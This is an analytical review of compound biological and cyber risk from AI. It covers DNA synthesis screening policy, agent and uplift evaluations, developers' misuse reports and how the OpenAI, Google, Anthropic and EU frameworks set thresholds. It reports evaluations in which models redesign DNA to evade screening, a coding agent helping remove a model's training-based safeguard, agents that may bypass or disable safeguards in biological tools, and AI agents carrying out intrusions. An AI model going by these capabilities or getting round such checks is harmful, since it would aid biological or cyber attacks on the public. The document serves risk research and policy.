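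- The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) supports the development of technical standards for screening. It moved from the House to the Senate in July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse. NTI wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to agree on a single bill and pass it early in the next Congress.

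Mehta and Hopkins report that a proposed European Union law, expected to be adopted in 2027, would require screening and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Britain has published voluntary guidance, and a New Zealand bill has stalled in a dispute over its rules on genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the industry's screening consortium.

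### Who has to protect the screening systems

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) sets no cybersecurity duty for suppliers, so it would not require them to protect their screening software or records from tampering. The "strong data security and confidentiality standards" it calls for apply to the government's own system for updating the list of sequences of concern. A separate provision would have suppliers send information about suspicious orders to a shared service in a way that protects customers' privacy.

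The bill would also require suppliers to undergo unannounced tests, and companies that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. The tests would examine whether a supplier had properly checked orders and customers, so a company with badly protected computers could still pass every one. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and might add security requirements, though the bill does not oblige it to.

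The 2024 US framework included some basic information security requirements, according to the forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. The November 2026 policy has replaced that framework. NTI's summary of what suppliers must now do mentions no cybersecurity duty, though a short summary might omit one.

The new policy will make such duties more important. It relies on verified screening services, a single federal method for deciding which sequences are of concern, and records that suppliers keep for years. Common standards should improve the weakest screening, but one error or intrusion could then affect many suppliers. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. Each machine must block any job that a verified service has not authorised, so the safeguard will partly depend on the security of a device that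 the supplier no longer controls.

IFP says that modern cryptography could allow screening even on machines with no internet connection, and that building in protection now would be far easier than adding it to thousands of machines later. As of June 2026, IFP knew of nobody working full-time on the problem.

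## Tests and observed use of AI models that have both capabilities

Researchers have tested AI models on biology and on computer intrusion, but mostly separately. General AI agents can run specialised biological software and outperform many trained biologists at laboratory planning that involves programming. Spies and criminals use general models for much of the work of breaking into computers. There is much less evidence on the two capabilities together. The closest tests combine biology with ordinary programming, and two large trials with human participants each gave people AI help in only one domain. These results are good evidence that models have each capability, but they do not show whether the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects.

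### Agents that operate biological software

Specialised biological models are hard for outsiders to use. The user has to choose the right model, prepare the data, adjust the settings and work out why the program has crashed. An AI agent that did all this would remove a barrier that keeps many people from using these models, whether for beneficial or harmful purposes.

In June 2026 RAND published *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven general models from early 2026. Four were closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, and three were open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the first part, agents with web access had to pick a suitable tool for a task. RAND wrote 61 questions, each in two versions, one with a list of 53 tools to choose from and one without.

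Six of the seven models, when given the list, scored above 80% on 32 plain questions about what tools do. Many scores were between about 30% and 70% on 29 questions that described a biological design goal with some potential for harm. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues note that the second set of questions may have been harder.

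In the second part, agents had to run two tools, one that predicts how viral proteins might change to escape immunity and one that designs new proteins. Each agent made ten attempts at each version of a task. Those that tried usually took a sensible approach and often finished, but few succeeded every time. Many failures came from a single mistake, such as mishandling data. Lee and colleagues think an attentive user could probably have prevented many of these failures, even one who didn't know the software at first.

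Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, probably two of the strongest models in the group, completed few of the virus-related tasks because they refused or a content filter stopped them. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the best models could do without safeguards. The open-weight models refused much less often, and they were about as reliable as the closed ones on a harmless protein, though that task was too easy to rule out a gap in ability. Even so, a refusal by one company's model gives limited protection if people can download a comparable model that does not refuse.

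RAND also varied how much biological guidance the agents received, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. Detailed guidance helped with the harmless protein but did not help consistently elsewhere, and on a more complicated protein the results got worse as the guidance increased. This is a reason to test combinations rather than assume that two things that seem helpful separately will help more together.

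All of this work took place on computers. RAND did not check whether any of the designed proteins would function, and it told the agents to give a demonstration rather than attempt the long filtering process that a real design project needs.

### How agents compare with biologists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with biologists on three tasks. The biologists had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology experience and at least two years of programming experience. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. Eight AI models each attempted every task ten times. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, excluding refused attempts.

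| Task | Biologists | Models | Models with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA for assembly | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0 |
| Redesigning DNA so that screening misses it | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0 |

The paper concludes that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, which is too strong a claim for the screening task. Four of the eight models refused that task on all or nearly all attempts, and the weakest of the other four ranked at the 54th percentile of the experts. Between 9 and 13 biologists completed each task, so one or two more strong participants could have put that model below the median.

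The biologists were also at a disadvantage because all three tasks required them to write code, and several made programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues point out that an expert would normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand. The gap between 0.33 and 1.00 therefore partly reflects how well the biologists program. SecureBio, which led the work, suggests in its plain-language account, *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, that the screening task may be the more relevant measure for biosecurity because it depended more on biological creativity. People were most competitive with the models on that task.

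Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. The model wrote the robot's instructions, and a human assistant passed error messages to it until the program ran. In all three experiments, the robot correctly assembled DNA from a standard commercial kit. Automation can evidently replace some manual skill, but a person still had to supply the laboratory and tell the model where everything was. SecureBio says that the benchmark covers "a narrow slice" of what a biological attack would require, and that the findings do not establish that AI has lowered the threshold for developing a weapon.

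### Why coding skill is different from cyber capability

RAND's assessment and ABC-Bench both test biology and programming skills together, but not cyber capability. An agent that runs a protein-design program or writes instructions for its user's own robot does not break into any computer system. Even the screening task in ABC-Bench concerns whether software recognises a sequence, not whether an agent can tamper with a supplier's computers.

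The same distinction applies to a case study from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reported in April 2026 that a coding agent had helped a non-biologist undo a safeguard that relied on leaving certain data out of a biological model's training.

The study had a single participant, who was one of its authors and had worked as an AI engineer, so it is weak evidence about people with no technical background. It had no comparison group. The participant could use published code that an earlier team of experts had not had, which makes it hard to say how much of the time saved was due to the agent. The modified model's improvement was not statistically significant on data it had not seen in training. Righetti and colleagues judged that the actual risk was most likely low, because other public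 models were already better at some of the tasks that matter for misuse.

They still consider the result a warning about future models, and they may well be right. A safeguard that works because few people can retrain a model will weaken as agents learn to do the retraining. But anyone may download and modify this model, so undoing its safeguard did not require breaking into a computer system.

Programming and cyber skill often go together, because finding a flaw in software requires understanding code. But a model with little ability to break into computers could still do well on every test described so far. On this evidence, programming is the skill that most clearly extends what a general model can do in biology, and a model's cyber rating could be a poor guide to its programming skill.

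### Risks that tests of separate parts could miss

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, argued in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that testing an AI agent and a specialist biological model separately could miss the risk of combining them. An agent can plan and use software but may lack the specialist model's ability to design proteins. The specialist model cannot plan a project or explain itself to a beginner. A tester who examined each one alone might conclude that the agent knows too little to be dangerous and that only experts could use the specialist model, even though the two together might let a beginner get results that normally require a specialist.

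The Forum says this could increase risk by enabling more people to use existing biological capabilities, or by enabling experts to achieve things that were previously impractical. It recommends that developers test agents and biological tools together. It also recommends monitoring whole sequences of actions, because a harmful project might not be visible in any single exchange with the user.

The reasoning is sound and would apply equally to a model that combined biological and cyber capability. But the Forum's brief concerns agents and biological tools, and most of its statements are about what such systems may do. It cites RAND's assessment as evidence, but that assessment deliberately scored how agents handled the tools, not how good the designs were. The assessment supports the claim that agents make the tools easier to use, but it does not measure whether an agent and a tool together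 create more danger than would be expected from their separate effects.

The Frontier Model Forum mentions recent experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside biological tools. This comes closer to compound risk because skill with software would weaken a protection against biological misuse, which is the simplest way the two capabilities can combine. It is less clear how much cyber capability this takes. People who run a tool on their own computer can often change it, so removing a safeguard may need only ordinary programming. An agent that defeated the protections on someone else's well-defended system would be much stronger evidence.

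### Whether practical skill is still the bottleneck

Better software matters less if beginners still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Active Site, is the largest public trial on this point. It found that using AI models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together imitate the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

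Only four people with AI and five without it completed the three central tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI reduced the chance of success by three-quarters, or that it multiplied it by 2.6. Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger proportion of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

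Participants did not find the models especially helpful. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell during the study.

One explanation is that beginners lacked practical skills that written advice cannot supply. A later analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice also contributed. It examined a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and join them. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so manual work looked like the main obstacle.

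But many participants requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Their laboratory notebooks indicate that only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished.

That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Practical skill was still an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a correct plan failed. But it was a smaller obstacle than it first seemed, because the models' mistakes caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but a repeat with current ones could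 well find a larger effect.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that laboratory inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest form of biological misuse would need only basic skills. This essay and the reanalysis are not fully independent, since SecureBio published both and Mak contributed to both. The trial results are also a reason not to dismiss the barrier. More than nine in ten participants, most of them students, failed to complete the central tasks despite having two months and a fully equipped laboratory.

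Smaller laboratory trials are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten, which tended to favour AI but was too small to be informative.

The benefit is clearer in biological tasks that people do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported the best-known figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This figure is easy to misread because its confidence interval is for an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4, and novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

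Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more from AI, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Experts would mostly gain speed and breadth. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how AI affected participants' ability to grow cells, but few of their participants had much experience.

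### A similar trial in computer intrusion

Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a comparable trial in cybersecurity, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people a series of challenges that made up three simulated attacks. Half of the participants could use AI models.

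Almost nobody completed the harder simulations, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues say there is limited evidence that novices gain more. Novices benefited most on the first questions of each simulation, which suggests that AI helped them more with getting started than with finishing.

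Similarly, AI users in the biology trial progressed through more steps but did not complete the central tasks more often. Most beginners using 2025 models might therefore have been unable to complete a project that needed both kinds of skill, because they would have made progress on both parts without finishing either.

That conclusion may not hold for current models. Participants in the cyber trial used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI has since rated a newer general model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High". A beginner's ability to follow advice does not matter when an agent carries out an intrusion itself, but it still matters in laboratory work unless a robot takes over. That bottleneck is therefore likely to disappear sooner in computer intrusion than in biology.

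Combining the two trials would not give a reliable estimate of what a person could do with both kinds of help, because only the cyber trial tested models with some of their safeguards working. The biology trial used models without safety filters. In the cyber trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

### How developers control models that are strong in both

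By May 2026 OpenAI had rated a single model, GPT-5.5 Instant, "High" in both domains. Anthropic also takes precautions in both. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports that the company's latest models have stronger safeguards against biological research that could also help someone make weapons. Anthropic says that safeguards on Claude Mythos, one of its most capable models, greatly reduce the model's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Righetti and colleagues cite Mythos as an example of a model whose developer tests whether it can help people operate biological tools.

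High ratings in two domains show that a model passed a test in each, but they do not measure what it can do when a task needs both. Righetti and colleagues make a similar criticism of testing within biology. Companies commonly check whether a model gives dangerous biological advice or can operate specialised tools, but do not appear to study systematically whether it can modify those tools or build new ones.

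Safeguards also differ considerably between developers. Liu and colleagues concealed the purpose of their screening task. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic detected it anyway and refused every attempt, while some other models, including the open-weight ones, rarely refused. A person who is refused help by one company's model could therefore still get it from another model.

Refusing everyone also denies help to security engineers and vaccine researchers, who have good reasons to ask for it. Some developers have therefore set up trusted-access programmes, which give verified users capabilities that the public cannot have. OpenAI runs one for cybersecurity, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Righetti and colleagues recommend the same approach for powerful biological models. Liu and colleagues would let accredited researchers use AI to design DNA and program robots, but would block help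 with evading screening more generally.

Such programmes could reduce compound risk if developers approved people for each domain separately. A hospital's security engineer might then get full help with computer security but no sensitive biological help, even from a model that could provide both. Few people would have access to both capabilities. Separate approval would be much less useful if users could easily get the other capability from an open-weight model.

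The security of users' accounts also matters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how people have abused its models, describes a case in which criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking who opened an account does not reveal who is using it later, so developers also need to watch for changes in how it is used.

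### What misuse reports describe

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups cases into seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse. The people involved mostly used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Mythos and Fable models.

In one cyber case, a group that Anthropic connects to Russian espionage automated much of its work with AI and targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another, criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

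That is a much larger effect than Aguirre and colleagues measured, for several possible reasons. Some of the attackers in Anthropic's cases were experienced, while the trial concentrated on less skilled people. Many of the cases also involved agents that acted on their own, and some involved newer models. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, had no comparison group, and could only estimate what the attackers would have achieved without AI. The cases are strong evidence that AI now carries out serious intrusions, but weaker evidence about how much it helps attackers on average.

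The biological evidence is weaker. Ortutay describes a case in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research could be very dangerous, but applying for a grant is an unusual step for someone planning an attack in secret. The applicant might have been a scientist with poor judgement or an unusual view of the risks. The case is an example of the requests that models receive, but it provides little evidence about whether terrorists are using the models.

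None of these cases involved one person or group using both capabilities. The biological request that Ortutay describes did not involve breaking into a computer. The Russian group's known targets were government bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, and it was especially interested in military drones. The criminals wanted data they could sell or use for extortion.

The Russian case does have a connection to biology. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, another name for APT29, the hackers whom three governments accused in 2020 of targeting COVID-19 vaccine research. An organisation that has already taken an interest in biological research may therefore now have AI that speeds up its intrusions. In 2020 it apparently wanted to copy a vaccine, so this is evidence of a threat to disease response, not of an interest in biological weapons.

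A company's records could easily miss someone who used both capabilities. If a person asked one developer's model about biology and used another's to break into a computer, each company would see only half of the activity. Neither would see anything done with a downloaded model. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate, which could help to connect the two activities. But misuse reports that put biological and cyber cases in separate chapters are not well suited to finding overlap between them. Companies could easily improve these reports by adding a sentence that says whether they looked for it.

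### What a test of the interaction would need

The trials by Hong and Aguirre and their colleagues cannot measure an interaction, because each varied access to AI in one domain only. Researchers would need a harmless task with a biological part and a computer-security part, and four groups of participants. One group would have no AI help, one would have help with biology, one would have help with computer security, and one would have both. This is called a two-by-two design. Suppose it produced these invented success rates:

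| | No help with computer security | Help with computer security |
|---|---|---|
| No help with biology | 5% | 10% |
| Help with biology | 10% | 25% |

Each kind of help alone adds 5 percentage points, so if the effects simply added, 15% of the last group would succeed. The actual figure is 25%, which is 10 points higher. Half of that excess would arise even if each kind of help only doubled the chance of completing its own part. Two separate trials would have shown the two 5-point effects but not the excess. A trial comparing only the first and last groups would have shown a 20-point rise, but not how much of it came from the combination.

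Measuring this with people would require a large, expensive trial. With 40 participants in each group, about the same total as in the trials above, the excess of 10 points would have a standard error of about 10 points, so chance could easily produce a result that large. Researchers would need about 325 people in each group, or 1,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that even simpler studies are difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run.

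AI agents would be cheaper to test than people, because researchers can run the same short task several hundred times. Ten attempts per condition, the number RAND and ABC-Bench used, would be far too few, since the standard error in this example would be about 20 points. The result would apply only to work an agent can do on a computer and would leave out any difficulty that remains in the laboratory.

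The four conditions should also use the same underlying model, so that researchers do not mistake greater general ability for an interaction. A developer could do this by blocking a model's help in one domain at a time. Each block would have to leave the rest of the task open. In RAND's assessment, a refusal often ended the whole attempt. If refusals did the same in this test, each capability would look weaker on its own than it is, and the test would exaggerate the interaction.

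A fifth condition, in which one model helped with the biological work and another with the cyber work, would test whether it matters that a single model has both capabilities. Developers could keep the task confidential and publish only the success rates and the number of attempts, from which outsiders could calculate the size of the interaction and its uncertainty.

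## What safety frameworks and laws say about combined risks

The main safety frameworks, and the laws that now require them, treat biological and cyber capabilities as separate risks. If a developer's tests revealed a large interaction between the two, it would have no written threshold to apply. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI comes closest to a rule on combinations. It requires developers who sign it to judge whether "the overall systemic risk" from a model is acceptable, but does not define the phrase. Anthropic has also promised an overall assessment of risk. Some frameworks already set thresholds that a model meets only by having two or more capabilities together, but not for this pair.

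### OpenAI's two scales

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability each for cyber offence and CBRN threats, paraphrased in the table.

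| Tier | Cyber offence | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About as much help as public sources give, or practical help with known methods | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks that stop small organisations from expanding their operations | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help |

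No tier covers biological and cyber capabilities together. A model at tier 2 in both does not move to tier 3 in either, however much the two capabilities might add to each other. When OpenAI decides whether to accept the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards), it reviews the tiers for each category and adds a safety margin. It describes parts of its assessment as "holistic", which would leave room to consider a combination, but it does not commit to doing so.

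OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. This safety margin gives some indirect protection against combined risks. A model close to both the biological and cyber thresholds might get both sets of safeguards, even though no rule mentions the combination.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is the company's own policy on the most serious risks, and can go beyond what the law requires. The second version, dated 15 April 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025), tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement separately, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. These levels correspond closely to the second and third tiers in the table. A model that reaches "High" in both biology and cybersecurity, as GPT-5.5 Instant did, gets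 a rating for each but none for the combination.

The two documents also cover different scales of harm. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The governance framework includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. A combined harm could therefore be large enough to fall under the governance framework but too small for the Preparedness Framework.

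### Google's safeguards for each level

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) covers Google DeepMind's models. It sets one "critical capability level" for CBRN and one for cyber, plus a lower CBRN level for risks that are significant but not severe. The critical CBRN level concerns help to people with low to medium resources, and the cyber level concerns help with high-impact attacks. In both cases, Google measures that help against a world without generative AI.

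Google is unusually explicit that it considers capability levels one at a time. Its framework covers only the safeguards needed to make the risk acceptable "relative just to the specific" capability level. Google may apply stricter safeguards for other reasons, but the framework does not list a second dangerous capability as one of them.

A related rule, which could matter more, is that Google deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the critical levels. Suppose each level is 100 on some scale, and a model scores 95 for biology and 95 for cyber. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented.) The model passes, even if the two capabilities together create as much danger as a score of 110 in one of them. Google also sets earlier "alert thresholds", which prompt a closer look as a model approaches a critical level, but that review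 concerns only that level.

The security advice shows how reasoning about each risk separately can miss something. For both critical levels, Google recommends the same protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. It says a leak of CBRN capability could be very damaging, but the people who would gain most from it are unlikely to be able to steal a model. For cyber, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm.

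Each explanation is reasonable for a model with only one of the capabilities. If a model has both, a well-resourced thief could steal it for its cyber capability and also obtain its biological capability, which is hard to defend against. This probably adds modestly to the risk, because a state that stole a model for its cyber capability would have little reason to share the biological part. But neither explanation covers this case, and an assessor who worked through the levels separately would have no reason to consider it.

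Google's method for setting the levels would allow one that combines biological and cyber capabilities. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then works out "the minimal set of capabilities" that a model needs for each. If one of those paths required both capabilities, the resulting level would require both too. It is unclear from the framework whether Google looked for such a path and found none important enough, or did not look.

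The interactions Google discusses are between general abilities and particular risks. Its assessments cover "cross-cutting" capabilities such as tool use and scientific understanding, and it describes a model's ability to speed up AI research as a risk factor for several kinds of harm.

### Anthropic's overall assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The other two thresholds concern misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers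 did not intend, and the automation of research.

Anthropic's policy has thresholds for biological capability but not for cyber capability. The company covers cyber capability in a separate document with a different purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with Californian law. That framework describes a tiered system for risks that include cyber offence and CBRN.

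Of these company frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy has the clearest commitment to an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that analyses the residual risk from each threat and then gives an overall risk assessment. The company must also explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. When outside experts review a report, they will comment on the overall level of risk as well as the quality of the reasoning.

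The policy states the promise in one sentence and doesn't explain how to get from the separate risks to the overall one. Anthropic could add up the risks, report the largest, or study how they affect each other. It also doesn't have to include cyber misuse, because the threats that every report must cover come from the four thresholds, though it may add others.

The word "overall" is ambiguous. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives an "overall assessment of risk", but this means the total risk from several pathways within one threat, not the total across threats.

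### Thresholds that already combine capabilities

Google and Anthropic already use conjunctive thresholds, which are met only when several conditions hold at once. Google's framework has one for models that might undermine human control. A model reaches it only if it has enough "situational awareness", the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment, and enough stealth to get around basic oversight. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI requires that people rely heavily on the system, that it have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that it have at least a moderate capacity to act on its own and conceal what it does.

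OpenAI's top tiers for cyber and CBRN each list two capabilities joined by "or", so a model needs only one of them to qualify.

Developers can evidently write and use a threshold with more than one condition. But the examples combine abilities that don't call for a strong response alone. A model that understands its situation but cannot hide anything is not very threatening, and neither is one that could hide its actions but does not know where it is running. The threshold for the pair therefore provides most of the protection. Biological and cyber capabilities are each dangerous alone and already have their own thresholds, so a combined threshold would add less protection.

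### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed text on combinations is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission says the part on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

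The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must also define measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached.

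Up to this point, the Code resembles the company frameworks, but Measure 4.1 goes further. It requires a signatory to describe how it will decide whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, justify that method, and apply it with a safety margin. The signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. On paper, then, a signatory could find a model's biological and cyber risks acceptable individually and still have to withhold the model because the overall risk was unacceptable.

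The Code's glossary also defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might cause such risk "alone or in combination with other factors". Offensive cyber capability and CBRN capability are the first two entries on the Code's list of these sources. The Code also lists "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics that can contribute to a risk being systemic, meaning that the risk "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions".

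That explanation fits cases where one harm triggers another better than cases where one harm weakens the response to another. For example, an attack on hospital computers during an epidemic would make the epidemic deadlier but would not trigger it. However, the list is meant to help developers identify risks, so a narrow definition would not stop a signatory from also considering harms that weaken a response.

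Together, these passages of the Code would allow a threshold for biological and cyber capabilities combined. Signatories must assess the four named risks and look for others that could stem from their models. If a signatory concluded that biological and cyber capabilities together create a distinct systemic risk, it would have to define tiers for that risk, or other criteria if tiers were unsuitable. But the Code does not require signatories to reach that conclusion or to examine this combination.

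The Code deals more directly with attacks on a developer's own safeguards. The safety margin must allow for the possibility that someone will circumvent, deactivate or subvert them. Developers must also base their protections against theft on their models' current and expected capabilities. The definition of an insider threat includes AI models. If a model's cyber capability makes its biological safeguards easier to defeat, a signatory should therefore account for that when assessing the biological risk.

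Other people's safeguards get less attention. The list of risk sources includes the balance between attack and defence and the vulnerability of the environment a model might affect. A signatory could read those entries as covering the computers of a DNA supplier or a hospital, but it is largely free to decide whether to do so.

### What "overall systemic risk" could mean

The glossary defines systemic risk tiers, sources and scenarios, but not overall systemic risk. To see why that matters, suppose a developer accepts up to 2.5 units of expected harm from any single risk and up to 4 units overall. A model adds 2 units through biological misuse, 1.5 through cyber misuse and 1 through the interaction between them. Each amount is within the limit for a single risk, but the total of 4.5 exceeds the overall limit.

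| Reading of "overall" | Overall risk | Within the limit of 4? |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single risk | 2 | Yes |
| The sum of the separate risks | 3.5 | Yes |
| The sum plus the interaction | 4.5 | No |

The first reading is hard to defend because if every single risk is within its limit, so is the largest, and the extra duty would usually add nothing. The second gives the duty some effect but leaves out compound risk. The third fits best with the Code's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. I think the third is the best reading, but a developer could make a respectable case for the second.

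The third reading is difficult to apply because developers gather evidence, test models and estimate harm for each risk separately before they make the decision. No step requires them to estimate how one risk changes another, although the overall judgement depends on that estimate. They may also express their estimates in words. A developer that rated one risk "moderate" and another "high" could not add the two, and would have to rely on judgement alone to assess the overall risk.

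The overall risk also includes manipulation and loss of control, so a signatory could assess it carefully without isolating the combined effect of biological and cyber capabilities.

Outsiders cannot easily find out how signatories have interpreted the duty. Signatories must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, access to their full frameworks, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI's governance framework, one such summary, repeats the Code's division into separate risks but does not explain how the company judges overall risk, though the full version may.

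Reports of serious incidents could eventually give the AI Office some evidence about compound risk, but only after someone has been harmed. Signatories must describe the chain of events that led to an incident and any safeguards that failed. If one capability had weakened a defence against the other, a good report would include that.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for developers to adapt, repeats in its summary that the developer will analyse each risk and the overall systemic risk. An earlier version also proposed considering a risk's "cascade potential" when deciding which additional risks to assess. METR cautions that the example is not state of the art and is not what METR would recommend if the law did not require such documents.

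### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

American state laws define the harm that developers must guard against and let companies set the tiers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

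The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments lowered the casualty threshold to 50 people and brought the definition close to California's. A developer that assesses catastrophic risk for California should therefore have little to change for New York. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

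These definitions handle combinations better than separate tiers do in one respect, because they count the total harm from an incident. They do not appear to require all the harm to come from one kind of conduct. If two of the listed kinds each caused 30 deaths in a single incident, the total of 60 would be above the limit, although neither would be on its own.

The words "single incident" make it harder to count separate harms together. If a cyberattack by one group made an unrelated outbreak deadlier, a lawyer could argue that these were two incidents, each below the limit. Past attacks on hospitals make this the most plausible kind of compound risk, and it is also where the dispute would matter most.

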